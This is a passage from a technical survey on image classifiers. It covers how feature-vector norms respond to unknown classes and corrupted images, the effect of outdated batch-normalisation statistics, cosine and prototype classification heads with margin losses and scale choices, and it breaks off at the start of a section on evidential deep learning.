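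When the researchers compared only misclassified CIFAR-10 images with the house numbers, the AUROC of the norm dropped to 0.672. Misclassified images must therefore have feature vectors closer in length to those of house numbers, which suggests that the norm also contains some information about errors on known classes.

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer an explanation. They use the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. After a ReLU no entry is negative, so this is simply the sum of the entries. They then simplify the head by replacing every positive weight with +1 and every other weight with −1, and call the result a hidden classifier. For class $k$, its score is

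$$\psi_k = \sum_i b_{k,i}\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is entry $i$ of the feature vector and $b_{k,i}$ is the simplified weight, either +1 or −1.

Each entry can add at most its own value to a score, so no score can exceed the L1 norm. A class reaches this maximum if its simplified weight is +1 for every active entry. Suppose an image of a dog has the features (3, 0, 2, 0), and the simplified weights are (+1, −1, +1, −1) for dog and (−1, +1, +1, −1) for cat. The dog score is 5, which equals the L1 norm, and the cat score is −1. Park and colleagues argue that training encourages this alignment, so the norm of a well-recognised image's feature vector equals the top score of the hidden classifier. If unknown images get low scores from this classifier, they should have short feature vectors.

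The argument is stronger for known images than for unknown ones, because an unknown image's feature vector can be long without matching any class. For example, the features (1, 1, 1, 1) would score 0 for both dog and cat, yet their L1 norm would be 4. The researchers prove an upper limit on the gap between the norm and a class's score, but this limit grows with the mismatch between the active entries and the class's positive weights.

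In experiments with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, the labels affected whether training images got longer feature vectors than unknown images. Networks that had to tell labels apart developed this difference even if the labels were random, but a network that received the same label for every image did not. With random labels, the difference did not carry over to new CIFAR-10 images, which requires images with the same label to have something in common. Weight decay shortened all the vectors but left the difference between known and unknown images in place.

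The size of the difference also depends on the dataset and network. On CIFAR-10, the L1 norm had an average AUROC of 0.924 over five collections of unknown images. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and four other collections, the average was only 0.580, and the FPR95 was 95.2%, no better than guessing. The ImageNet network was trained with contrastive learning and given a classifier head only afterwards, which may have contributed to the poor result.

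Dividing the L1 norm by the number of active entries raised the AUROC on ImageNet to 0.923. Known images therefore tended to have fewer active entries with a larger average value, although the totals were similar. This seems to conflict with the large entries that Sun and colleagues found for unknown images, but they averaged each entry over many images, whereas the ratio averages the active entries within one image. If many plant photographs activate the same few entries, those entries will have high averages across the photographs even if each photograph's active entries are of ordinary size. The different training methods could also explain part of the conflict.

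Feature vectors can also be shorter when known classes appear in an unfamiliar style. In *Larger Norm More Transferable*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that learn from labelled images in one style and then have to recognise the same classes in another. They trained a network with two-dimensional features so they could plot the vectors directly. The vectors for images in the new style were short, clustering near the origin, where a small change can move them across a class boundary.

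The researchers then trained networks to lengthen the features of images in both styles, without using labels for the new one. These networks reached 67.3% accuracy on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles, compared with 46.1% for a ResNet trained only on the original style. On VisDA2017, another test of this kind, they reached 76.1%, compared with 52.4%. Stretching a finished feature vector would rarely change its predicted class, so the networks must have learned different features. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so longer vectors could still have made the remaining errors more confident.

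In face recognition, short feature vectors are a sign of poor-quality images. According to Park and colleagues, earlier researchers used the norm to reject unknown faces, and the MagFace method uses it to measure image quality. The later AdaFace method also uses the norm as a proxy for quality. But MagFace was designed to make the norm follow quality, so its success does not show that blur or noise would shorten the vectors of an ordinary classifier.

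### What happens as the damage increases

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured the effect of gradually increasing shift. They rotated handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset by larger and larger angles and added more and more noise to CIFAR-10 images. For successive layers, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{average of } \|W\phi\|^2 \text{ on shifted images}}{\text{average of } \|W\phi\|^2 \text{ on ordinary images}}$$

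where $\phi$ is the vector that enters a layer and $W$ is that layer's table of weights. In the later layers, the ratio fell as the rotation or noise increased, and the decline became larger from layer to layer. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trend on sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

The researchers measured each vector after multiplying it by the next layer's weights, so the ratio does not exactly compare feature norms. The product $W\phi$ can become shorter because $\phi$ itself does, or because $\phi$ turns towards directions that $W$ shrinks almost to zero. The researchers also found that the share of $\phi$'s squared length in the main directions of $W$ fell as the shift increased, so the second effect certainly played a part. If $W$ is the classifier head, the product is the vector of logits without biases, so either effect can lower confidence.

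They suggest that the shrinking builds up through the network. Training makes the weights respond mainly to the few directions that the training images use. Part of an unfamiliar image's vector lies outside these directions, and each layer removes some of that part, so the signal keeps getting weaker. Eventually the network's constants largely determine the output, which approaches the class frequencies in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each would have a probability of about 0.1.

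Kang and colleagues support this with a theorem about simplified ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up an input eventually pushes a ReLU network's confidence close to 100%. The two results are compatible because Hein and colleagues' proof needs inputs that can grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues' theorem applies only to inputs with a length of at most 1. For real images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, neither theorem shows which effect is stronger.

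The researchers also found exceptions. They altered MNIST digits with an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image, chosen to increase the network's loss. The altered digits produced longer internal vectors than the originals in every layer. The attack may push the vectors towards directions that the weights strongly amplify.

The other exception, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, provides the clearest example of ordinary noise lengthening a vector. Blurring the photographs shortened the vectors in one of the network's internal layers, and more blur shortened them further. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, lengthened the vectors and also raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect, but are not sure, that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

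This network predicts a number rather than a class, and the measurement is from an internal layer, but a classifier could behave the same way if it relied on texture to recognise a class. For example, noise that looked like fur or gravel might activate the units for that texture and lengthen the vector.

### The measurements side by side

The table lists the model, the kind of shift and the direction of change. "Unknown classes" means the images belong to none of the classes the network has learned.

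| Study | Model and training data | Shift | Quantity measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | One medical image each from two datasets, against one photograph | Spread of feature entries | Larger |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Unknown classes | Average of each feature entry | Some much larger |
| Tian and colleagues | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | Feature norm | Almost none |
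| Tian and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Unknown classes (house numbers) | Feature norm | Shorter |
| Park and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Unknown classes | L1 norm | Shorter |
| Park and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Unknown classes | L1 norm | Little difference |
| Xu and colleagues | Network with two feature entries | Known classes in a new style | Feature norm | Shorter |
| Kang and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Noise | Length after the next weights | Shorter in later layers |
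| Kang and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Sketches and renditions | Length after the next weights | Shorter in later layers |
| Kang and colleagues | Age estimation from faces | Blur | Length in an internal layer | Shorter |
| Kang and colleagues | Age estimation from faces | Impulse noise | Length in an internal layer | Longer |
| Kang and colleagues | Small network, MNIST | Adversarial attack | Length in all layers | Longer |

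Only a few of these rows compare corrupted images with clean ones from the same classes. Tian and colleagues give average norms for 15 types of corruption, but they measured them on a ResNet-18 that they had modified to make the norm respond to corruption. Its average norm fell from 0.73 on clean images to 0.66 under the brightness corruption, 0.28 under Gaussian noise and 0.27 under glass blur. A network can therefore learn to shorten its feature vectors under all 15 types, but these results do not show what an ordinary network does.

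All the networks in the table are convolutional or similar. In a vision transformer with a LayerNorm just before the head, noise has to affect confidence mainly through the feature vector's direction.

### Outdated batch-normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation, a step in most of these residual networks, could explain why some types of damage lengthen vectors and others shorten them. A convolutional network processes an image in many channels, each responding to a particular pattern. During training, batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset. After training, the network normally keeps using averages of the training means and standard deviations, even if new images have different ones.

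In an invented example, a channel responds to fine detail, which noise adds and blur removes. Its values follow a normal distribution, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clean training images. The gain is 1, the offset is 0, and a ReLU comes next.

| Images | Mean and standard deviation before | After using the training statistics | Average after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.40 |
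| Noisy | 4 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2.45 |
| Blurred | 1 and 0.5 | −1 and 0.5 | 0.004 |

Noise makes this channel's average output about six times as large, and blur reduces it almost to zero. If the network instead calculated the mean and standard deviation from the noisy or blurred images, the average would return to 0.40. A real network has many channels and layers, so the effects may partly cancel before they reach the feature vector.

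Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, found that corruption pushes the internal values of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 outside their training range. The network's predicted probabilities became worse as the distribution of its features moved further from the training distribution. They recalculated the batch normalisation statistics from each batch of test images, which requires no labels or retraining. This brought the values closer to their training range and improved accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

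About 100 images per batch were enough for most of the benefit. The researchers could also reuse the statistics from one batch for other images with the same corruption, with only a small loss. Using just 32 images, Benz and colleagues raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%, and that of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10-C from 78.4% to 86.8%.

Recalculating the statistics can also fix the typical feature norm. Nado and colleagues tested a network with a single batch-normalisation layer, placed just before the head. It kept most of the improvement in calibration. In such a network, if nothing else comes between this layer and the head, every channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the batch before the gain $\gamma_i$ and the offset $\beta_i$. The average squared feature norm of the batch is then

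$$\sum_i \left(\gamma_i^2 + \beta_i^2\right)$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. This sum contains only learned numbers, so it is the same for clean and noisy batches. Individual images can still have longer or shorter vectors than the average.

Recalculating the statistics changes the direction of the feature vectors as well as their norm, so the improvement should not be credited to the norm alone. In the experiment by Benz and colleagues, recalculation brought the features of noisy images closer in direction to those of the clean originals. The rise in accuracy also suggests a change in direction, since a change in length alone would seldom change the predicted class.

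For unknown classes, Sun and colleagues found that recalculating the statistics removed the unusually large averages. The AUROC for separating plants from ImageNet photographs rose from 0.900 to 0.996, compared with 0.962 for clipping. But their batches contained only unknown images, and a deployed system could assemble such batches only if it could already detect unknown images.

Outdated statistics cannot be the only cause of the large activations. Sun and colleagues saw similar patterns in networks with group normalisation, which calculates its statistics from each image, and with weight normalisation, which rescales the weights instead. Clipping also reduced average FPR95 in these networks, from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalisation and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalisation. Feature vectors also seem to shrink without outdated statistics, since Kang and colleagues found similar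 declines in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and without any normalisation.

Recalculation also has drawbacks when the shift is less uniform than an added corruption. On ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected in a similar way to ImageNet, it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% while improving its ECE from 0.085 to 0.065. When Nado and colleagues tried it on a network pretrained on 300 million other images, both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-C got worse, possibly because the original statistics already reflected many kinds of damaged image.

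### Damaged images and unknown classes

Some of the disagreement comes from treating a grainy photograph of a dog and a photograph of a house number as the same kind of test. The grainy photograph still contains the dog's outline, so it can strongly activate the units that respond to dogs, while the house number has no such outline. An AUROC of 0.905 for house numbers is therefore little evidence of how noise changes the feature vector of a dog photograph.

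The results of Tian and colleagues fit this explanation, since the norm barely changed with Gaussian noise but clearly separated house numbers. However, the networks had different training data, so the kind of input may not be the only reason for the difference. The noise experiments of Kang and colleagues show shrinking for known classes, although part of it came from changes in direction. Together, the measurements suggest that noise weakens the match with the class vectors more reliably than it changes the feature norm.

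Confidence measurements also suggest that corruption does not usually lengthen feature vectors much. In *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied common corruptions to images of known and unknown classes. Confidence fell for both, and it fell more for unknown images that started with high confidence than for known images that started with low confidence. Nado and colleagues also found lower confidence on ImageNet-C than on clean images, with either kind of batch statistics. Confidence alone doesn't show whether the norm changed, but if the corruptions did lengthen the vectors in these tests, the loss of a clear match to one class must have outweighed the effect on average.

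### When the norm does not fall enough

A classifier can become less confident on corrupted inputs and still be overconfident, because its accuracy can fall faster than its confidence. In the earlier three-class example, suppose clean images have a feature norm of 50, noisy images have cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 with the class vectors, and the classifier is right on 60% of the noisy images. Its confidence on them depends on how the noise changes the norm.

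| Effect of noise on the norm | Feature norm | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthens it by 40% | 70 | above 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 50 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Shortens it by 30% | 35 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Shortens it by 84% | 8 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The classifier is badly overconfident in the first three rows, although the norm rises in only one of them. For confidence to match accuracy, the norm would have to fall from 50 to about 8. A network whose feature vectors become shorter under noise can therefore still be overconfident, so measuring shorter vectors does not rule out the norm as a cause.

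The norm can distinguish noisy images from clean ones even when it is far too large for the softmax to produce sensible probabilities. If every clean image had a norm of 50 and every noisy one a norm of 35, the norm would separate them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but confidence on the noisy images would still be 0.97.

How corruption changes the feature norm also affects how much a normalised head can help. If noise lengthens the vectors, normalising them removes that source of overconfidence. If all vectors have about the same length, normalising them has roughly the same effect as choosing a new temperature, which may again be wrong for noisy images. If corrupted inputs produce shorter vectors, normalising discards information that could have lowered the classifier's confidence.

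## How does a cosine or prototype head work, and what does it ignore?

A cosine head scores each class by the angle between the feature vector and the class vector, so stretching or shrinking the feature vector has no effect. Confidence depends on these angles and on the scale, a number that multiplies every cosine. Noise can still turn the feature vector and change the prediction. If the scale is too large, the classifier is overconfident even though its logits have a fixed maximum.

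### From feature vector to probabilities

Suppose a classifier has two class vectors, (2, 0) for dog and (0, 7) for cat, and an image has the feature vector (3, 1). The head works in five steps.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Divide the feature vector by its length | (0.949, 0.316) |
| 2. Divide each class vector by its length | Dog (1, 0), cat (0, 1) |
| 3. Take the dot products, without adding a bias | Cosines 0.949 and 0.316 |
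| 4. Multiply the cosines by the scale, here 10 | Logits 9.49 and 3.16 |
| 5. Apply softmax | Probabilities 0.998 and 0.002 |

A standard head without biases would give dog a logit of 6 and cat a logit of 7. It would predict "cat" only because the cat vector is longer. The cosine head predicts "dog" because the feature vector points more nearly in that direction. As *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) explains, the class at the smallest angle to the feature vector always wins. The probability of class $k$ is

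$$p_k = \frac{e^{s\cos\theta_k}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $s$ is the scale and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the feature vector and the class vector.

*CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes the same head as setting the length of every feature vector to $s$. The scale therefore has the same effect as the feature norm in a standard head, but is the same for every image. In the earlier three-class example, with cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, a scale of 50 gives a confidence of 0.99, just as a feature norm of 50 did.

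Koromilas and colleagues argue that biases only move the boundaries between classes and carry no information about what the classes look like. Biases can still be useful when some classes are much more common than others. A standard head can favour a common class with a larger bias or a longer class vector, but a cosine head can do so only through the angles.

### Face recognition and margin losses

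The cosine head became popular in face recognition. A face verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person, often someone who was not in the training data. The system has no class vector for that person, so it compares the feature vectors of the two photographs, usually by their cosine. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *AdaCos*, point out that developers trained networks on dot products but then compared features by cosine. The 2017 method *NormFace* removed this mismatch by changing the softmax loss so that training optimises the cosine too.

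Researchers knew that normalising face features discards information about the quality of the photograph, which the feature norm reflects. According to *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), a survey of the field, the developers of L2-softmax gave all features the same norm so that clear frontal faces and blurred faces in extreme poses would get similar emphasis in training. Wang and colleagues argue that without normalisation, the network can lower its loss by giving easy examples much longer feature vectors than hard ones, which leaves less pressure to improve the angles.

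Later methods made the training task harder by adding a margin. CosFace subtracts a fixed amount $m$ from the cosine of the true class, so its logit becomes $s(\cos\theta - m)$. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) adds the margin to the angle instead, so the logit becomes $s\cos(\theta + m)$. For example, a feature vector at 40 degrees from its class vector has a cosine of 0.77. During training, an ArcFace margin of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) lowers this to 0.36, and a CosFace margin of 0.35 lowers it to 0.42. The network has to keep reducing the angle until the true class has the highest logit even with the margin applied.

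Deng and colleagues used a scale of 64, and one of their training sets contained 85,000 people. After training, they discarded the head and kept only the network that produces the feature vectors, so the softmax probabilities did not need to be calibrated. A developer who copies that scale into an ordinary image classifier is using a value chosen for a different purpose.

### Learned, averaged and fixed prototypes

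Each class vector in a cosine head is a prototype that represents the typical direction of its class. Some methods, including NormFace and the margin losses, train the prototypes together with the rest of the network.

Few-shot classifiers, which must recognise a new class from a handful of labelled images, usually calculate the prototype instead. The well-known prototypical network (ProtoNet), for example, averages the feature vectors of the labelled images in each class. *Diagnosing and Remedying Shot Sensitivity with Cosine Few-Shot Learners* (Wertheimer, Tang and Hariharan, 2022) describes a cosine version that normalises both this average and the feature vector of the new image, then multiplies their cosine by a learned scale.

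A third option is to place the prototypes before training and never move them, so that only the network learns. Koromilas and colleagues list several methods that space the prototypes evenly. In a plane, three evenly spaced vectors are 120 degrees apart and have a cosine of −1/2. For $K$ unit vectors whose pairs all have the same cosine $c$, the sum of the vectors has a squared length of

$$K + K(K-1)\,c$$

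A squared length cannot be negative, so $c$ cannot be lower than $-1/(K-1)$. With ten classes, the lowest possible cosine is −1/9, so the classes can be at most about 96 degrees apart. This arrangement requires feature vectors with at least nine entries.

The three kinds of prototype would coincide in an idealised end state of training called neural collapse. In this state, all feature vectors of a class are identical, the class means are evenly spaced, and each class vector points in the direction of its class mean. In real networks, the learned prototype, or class vector, can be far from the class mean. Deng and colleagues found that the average angle between a class vector and the centre of its class's features was 14 degrees with ArcFace but 44 degrees with a cosine head without a margin.

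A prototype head does not have to use cosines. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) compares cosine prototypes with Euclidean ones, which measure distance, and Gaussian ones, which represent a class by a probability distribution. The original ProtoNet uses the negative squared distance between the feature vector $z$ and the class mean $\mu_k$ as its logit, apart from a constant factor. Expanding the square gives

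$$-\|z-\mu_k\|^2 = -\|z\|^2 + 2\,\mu_k\cdot z - \|\mu_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms form a standard head with class vectors $2\mu_k$ and biases $-\|\mu_k\|^2$. A longer feature vector can therefore raise this head's confidence, as in an ordinary classifier. If the feature vector and the prototype both have length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta_k$, and the Euclidean and cosine versions agree up to a factor of two in the scale.

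### Why the cosines need a scale

Cosines run only from −1 to 1, which is too narrow a range for softmax to produce high probabilities. Suppose there are ten evenly spaced class vectors and the feature vector points exactly at one of them. Its cosine with that class vector is 1, and its cosine with each of the other nine is −1/9. The table shows the confidence for this perfect match.

| Scale | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
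|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Without a scale, a ten-class classifier would be right about every such image and still report a confidence of only 0.25.

The limit also interferes with training. At a scale of 1, a perfect match among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 1.38, compared with 2.30 for a uniform guess. With 10,000 people to recognise, the values are 8.2 and 9.2, so even perfect learning would reduce the loss by only about a ninth. *Deep Face Recognition* recounts the NormFace proof that the loss gets stuck at a very high value in this way. Zhang and colleagues add that the loss keeps changing the network even for images the network already matches perfectly.

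Wang and colleagues derive a lower limit for the scale. If $C$ is the number of classes and $P$ is the desired probability for a feature vector that coincides with its class vector, the scale must satisfy

$$s \ge \frac{C-1}{C}\,\log\frac{(C-1)P}{1-P}$$

For $P = 0.999$, the formula gives a scale of 8.2 with ten classes, 13.8 with a thousand and 18.3 with 85,000. It assumes that the class vectors are evenly spaced, which is impossible for 85,000 vectors in a 512-dimensional feature space, so the scale would have to be somewhat higher in practice.

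### Fixed, learned and input-dependent scales

A very large scale creates the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues found that, during training on faces, the angles between a feature vector and the wrong classes stayed near 90 degrees. If those angles are exactly 90 degrees and there are 2,000 classes, a photograph at 80 degrees from its true class is assigned to that class with a probability of 0.97 at a scale of 64, but only 0.08 at a scale of 30. At the larger scale, the loss is close to zero even for this very poor match, so training does little to improve the match.

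The researchers therefore propose choosing the scale so that the probability changes fastest at an angle of 45 degrees, halfway between a perfect match and a right angle. The probability there is about one half, which means that the true class contributes about as much to the softmax total as all the others combined. This leads to

$$s = \sqrt{2}\,\log(C-1)$$

For 2,000 classes, the formula gives a scale of 10.7. For ten classes it gives 3.1. At that scale, even an input that matches its class vector perfectly gets a confidence of only 0.78 when the class vectors are evenly spaced. The formula was designed for large face datasets and would leave an accurate ten-class classifier underconfident. Zhang and colleagues recommend AdaCos, which adjusts the scale throughout training.

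A network can also learn the scale during training, like any other weight. *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (2018) places a scale layer after the normalisation layer and gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the scale. Wang and colleagues prefer a fixed value, and observe that without a margin the loss keeps falling as the scale rises. A learned scale could therefore grow for the same reason that weight norms grow in an ordinary classifier, but the growth would be confined to one number, which a developer can read and correct.

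The scale can also differ between images. *SphereFace* (2017) normalises the class vectors but not the feature vector, so the logit before the margin is applied is $\|z\|\cos\theta_k$, and the feature norm acts as a separate scale for each image. Like temperature scaling, an input-dependent scale applied after training cannot correct a wrong prediction, but it can improve calibration if it is smaller for images the classifier is more likely to get wrong.

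### Bounded logits and calibration

The logits of a cosine head always lie between $-s$ and $s$, but this doesn't make its confidence accurate. Suppose the top class leads each of nine rivals by a cosine of 0.1, for example 0.5 against 0.4 (angles of 60 and 66 degrees). The confidence is 0.69 at a scale of 30 and 0.985 at a scale of 64. The more accurate value is the one closer to the fraction of such images that the classifier gets right, which the angles alone don't determine.

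Temperature scaling works on a cosine head as it does on any other. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.13 reduces a scale of 64 to about 30. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the new total gives the same result, so a user doesn't need the logits. But if corruption lowers accuracy without reducing the top class's lead enough, the cosine head remains overconfident.

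Because softmax uses only the differences between logits, its output also doesn't show how well the image matches the top class. The cosine does show this, and because it always lies between −1 and 1, a developer can set a threshold on it. In *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes*, Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues (2021) trained a network with a cosine head to classify every pixel, then looked for unfamiliar objects in synthetic street scenes by flagging the pixels whose highest cosine was low.

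This method reached an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.877 for the softmax confidence of an earlier network. At a threshold that caught 95% of the pixels from unfamiliar objects, it wrongly flagged 23.2% of ordinary pixels, compared with 33.7% for the earlier method. Because the two methods differ in both the head and the score, this comparison does not show how much the cosine head contributed on its own.

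### What the head is and is not invariant to

A calculation is invariant to a change that leaves its result the same. The following example shows which changes a cosine head is invariant to. The unit class vectors are (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B, the cosine head has a scale of 10, and the standard head has no biases.

| Feature vector | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Standard head | Cosine head |
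|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (3, 1) | 0.949 | 0.316 | A, 0.88 | A, 0.998 |
| Doubled, (6, 2) | 0.949 | 0.316 | A, 0.98 | A, 0.998 |
| With (2, 2) added, (5, 3) | 0.857 | 0.514 | A, 0.88 | A, 0.969 |
| Rotated by 30 degrees, (2.10, 2.37) | 0.663 | 0.748 | B, 0.57 | B, 0.70 |

Doubling the vector raises the standard head's confidence and does not affect the cosine head. Adding (2, 2) raises both of the standard head's logits by 2, so the difference between them stays the same, but it turns the vector away from A and lowers the cosine head's confidence. Rotation keeps the vector's length the same but makes both heads predict the wrong class. The cosine head therefore removes the effect of multiplying all entries by the same positive number, but not the effects of offsets or rotations.

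The cosine head is also affected by some changes that leave the standard head's output the same. Suppose the features have a third entry that neither class uses, so both class vectors have a zero there. If noise changes the features from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 5), the standard head's logits do not change. The cosines fall from 0.949 and 0.316 to 0.507 and 0.169 because the third entry makes the feature vector longer, and the cosine head's confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.967. This lower confidence can be an advantage if noise mostly adds activity that matches no class.

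Corrupting an input rarely multiplies all its features by the same number. Li, Hossain and colleagues (2018) found this in *DeepConsensus* when they used cosine prototypes to make a classifier invariant to magnification. A cosine depends only on the ratios between features, and they had expected these ratios to stay the same when an object was enlarged. But doubling the size of a handwritten digit image from 28 to 56 pixels reduced the black border on each side from 18 pixels to 4. The digit and its border changed by different factors, so the ratios changed too. The network also gave different features different weights, and the researchers tried to correct this with other activation functions but failed.

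Very short feature vectors are also a problem, because the same noise rotates them much more. The next table shows the effect of adding the noise (−0.2, 0.2) to the original vector and to one a tenth as long.

| Feature vector | After the noise | Turned by | Standard head | Cosine head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2.8, 1.2) | 5 degrees | A, 0.83 | A, 0.995 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) | 53 degrees | B, 0.55 | B, 0.998 |

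Before the noise, the short vector gave a confidence of 0.55 for A with the standard head and 0.998 with the cosine head. The noise switches the prediction to B with both heads, but only the standard head gives it low confidence. A cosine head ignores length, so its confidence can be just as high when the vector is so short that noise largely determines its direction. A vector of length zero has no direction, so software usually adds a small constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero.

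### Clean accuracy and ease of training

Normalising the features and class vectors without adding a margin can make a classifier slightly less accurate, as Deng and colleagues found on two face-verification tests, CFP-FP and AgeDB-30. With margins added, ArcFace reached 95.6% on CFP-FP and 95.2% on AgeDB-30, and CosFace reached 95.4% and 94.6%. The exact form of the margin may not matter much, since *Unifying Margin Based Softmax Losses in Face Recognition* (2023) reports similar results for all the margins when the networks train to convergence.

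Researchers disagree about how easy such networks are to train. Zhang and colleagues describe training with cosine losses as tricky and unstable, and warn that small changes to the settings can make it fail. Deng and colleagues state that ArcFace converges easily on any dataset. But *AirFace* (2019) reports that ArcFace training diverged for a small network, MobileFaceNet, unless the network was first trained with ordinary softmax. The margin is a plausible cause. At the start of training, the angles are close to 90 degrees, so an ArcFace margin of 0.5 at a scale of 64 lowers the true class's logit by about 31. With 10,000 people, the initial loss would be about 40, compared with about 9 without the margin.

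In few-shot learning, cosine prototypes make predictions depend less on which labelled examples are available. Wertheimer and colleagues gave ProtoNet classifiers one labelled image for each of five classes, recorded their predictions, and then replaced the labelled images. Classifiers that used Euclidean distance in both training and testing kept 48% of their predictions if trained with four images per class and 32% if trained with 32 images per class. The cosine versions kept 55% and 51%, respectively. Across several datasets and networks, the cosine versions were often more accurate with very few labelled images and often slightly less accurate with many.

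The clearest recent evidence on ease of training comes from prototypical-part models. These classify an image by comparing patches of it with learned prototypes of object parts, such as a bird's wing, so users can see which parts led to the answer. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues (2026) replaced Euclidean distance with cosine similarity in five such models and used an automated search to tune the training settings for each version.

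The paper's appendix also reports results for the original model, ProtoPNet, using Euclidean distance between normalised vectors. The table shows percentage accuracy on 200 bird species (CUB-200) and on dog breeds (Stanford Dogs), for the settings that did best on validation images.

| Images and network | Euclidean | Euclidean, normalised | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, DenseNet-161 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
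| Birds, ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Birds, VGG-19 | 69.2 | 67.3 | 73.4 |
| Dogs, DenseNet-161 | 81.5 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| Dogs, VGG-19 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 75.2 |

In four of the six rows, normalisation accounts for most of the improvement. With VGG-19 on birds it reduces accuracy, and with ResNet-50 on dogs it makes little difference. The rest of the improvement must come from other differences between the two versions. One is that ProtoPNet converts distances into similarities with a logarithm, which the cosine version doesn't need.

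Across five models, three networks and two datasets, cosine was more accurate in 29 of 30 comparisons and less accurate by 0.1 percentage points in the other. Some Euclidean versions hardly learned within the search. Deformable ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, for example, reached 10.4% accuracy on the dog dataset, against 83.9% with cosine. Most of the cosine models also needed fewer prototypes, and participants in a user study preferred the cosine prototypes by 3 to 2 when judging how similar they looked to the matching image parts.

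On photographs of cars, the tuned cosine version of ProtoPNet reached 84.5% accuracy with DenseNet-161, below the published 92.7% of a rival model, ST-ProtoPNet. The true difference may be smaller, because the original car dataset is no longer available and Moffett and colleagues used a copy with known labelling errors. They also compared cosine with Euclidean distance rather than with the dot product of a standard head, and they did not measure calibration.

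Koromilas and colleagues compare normalised heads with ordinary cross-entropy training. They changed the NormFace loss in two ways. One version, NTCE, compares each class vector with all the images in a training batch instead of comparing each image with the few class vectors, which gives it more comparisons to learn from. The other, NONL, leaves the true class out of the total in the softmax, so that pulling an image towards its own class does not interfere with pushing it away from the others. Both were more accurate than cross-entropy on four benchmarks, including ImageNet. They also matched cross-entropy's final feature geometry on four of five measures in under 7.5% of the training iterations. These results show that a normalised head need not reduce accuracy, but the improvement may come partly from the changed comparisons.

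## Does a cosine prototype layer stop evidential classifiers from inventing evidence?

An evidential classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each class and an uncertainty that falls as the total evidence rises. In the usual design, a longer feature vector can produce more evidence without matching any class better. A cosine layer removes this effect by ignoring the vector's length, and it also limits the evidence. But noise can still turn the vector towards a class, and training can raise the limit. Tang and colleagues combined a cosine layer with a stricter penalty on evidence, and their classifier, VI-EDL, detected noisy images better than seven other methods. Their experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from ignoring the vector's length, or whether the classifier's confidence is calibrated on noisy images.

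### Evidence, probabilities and stated uncertainty

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, introduced the standard version. They replaced the softmax with a function that never outputs negative numbers, such as a ReLU, and treated its output for class $k$ as the evidence $e_k$. With $K$ classes, the classifier then calculates

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

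The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. Its mean gives the expected probabilities $\hat{p}_k$, and a larger strength $S$ concentrates it around that mean. Without evidence, $S$ equals $K$, so the uncertainty $u$ is 1, and every class has the same expected probability.

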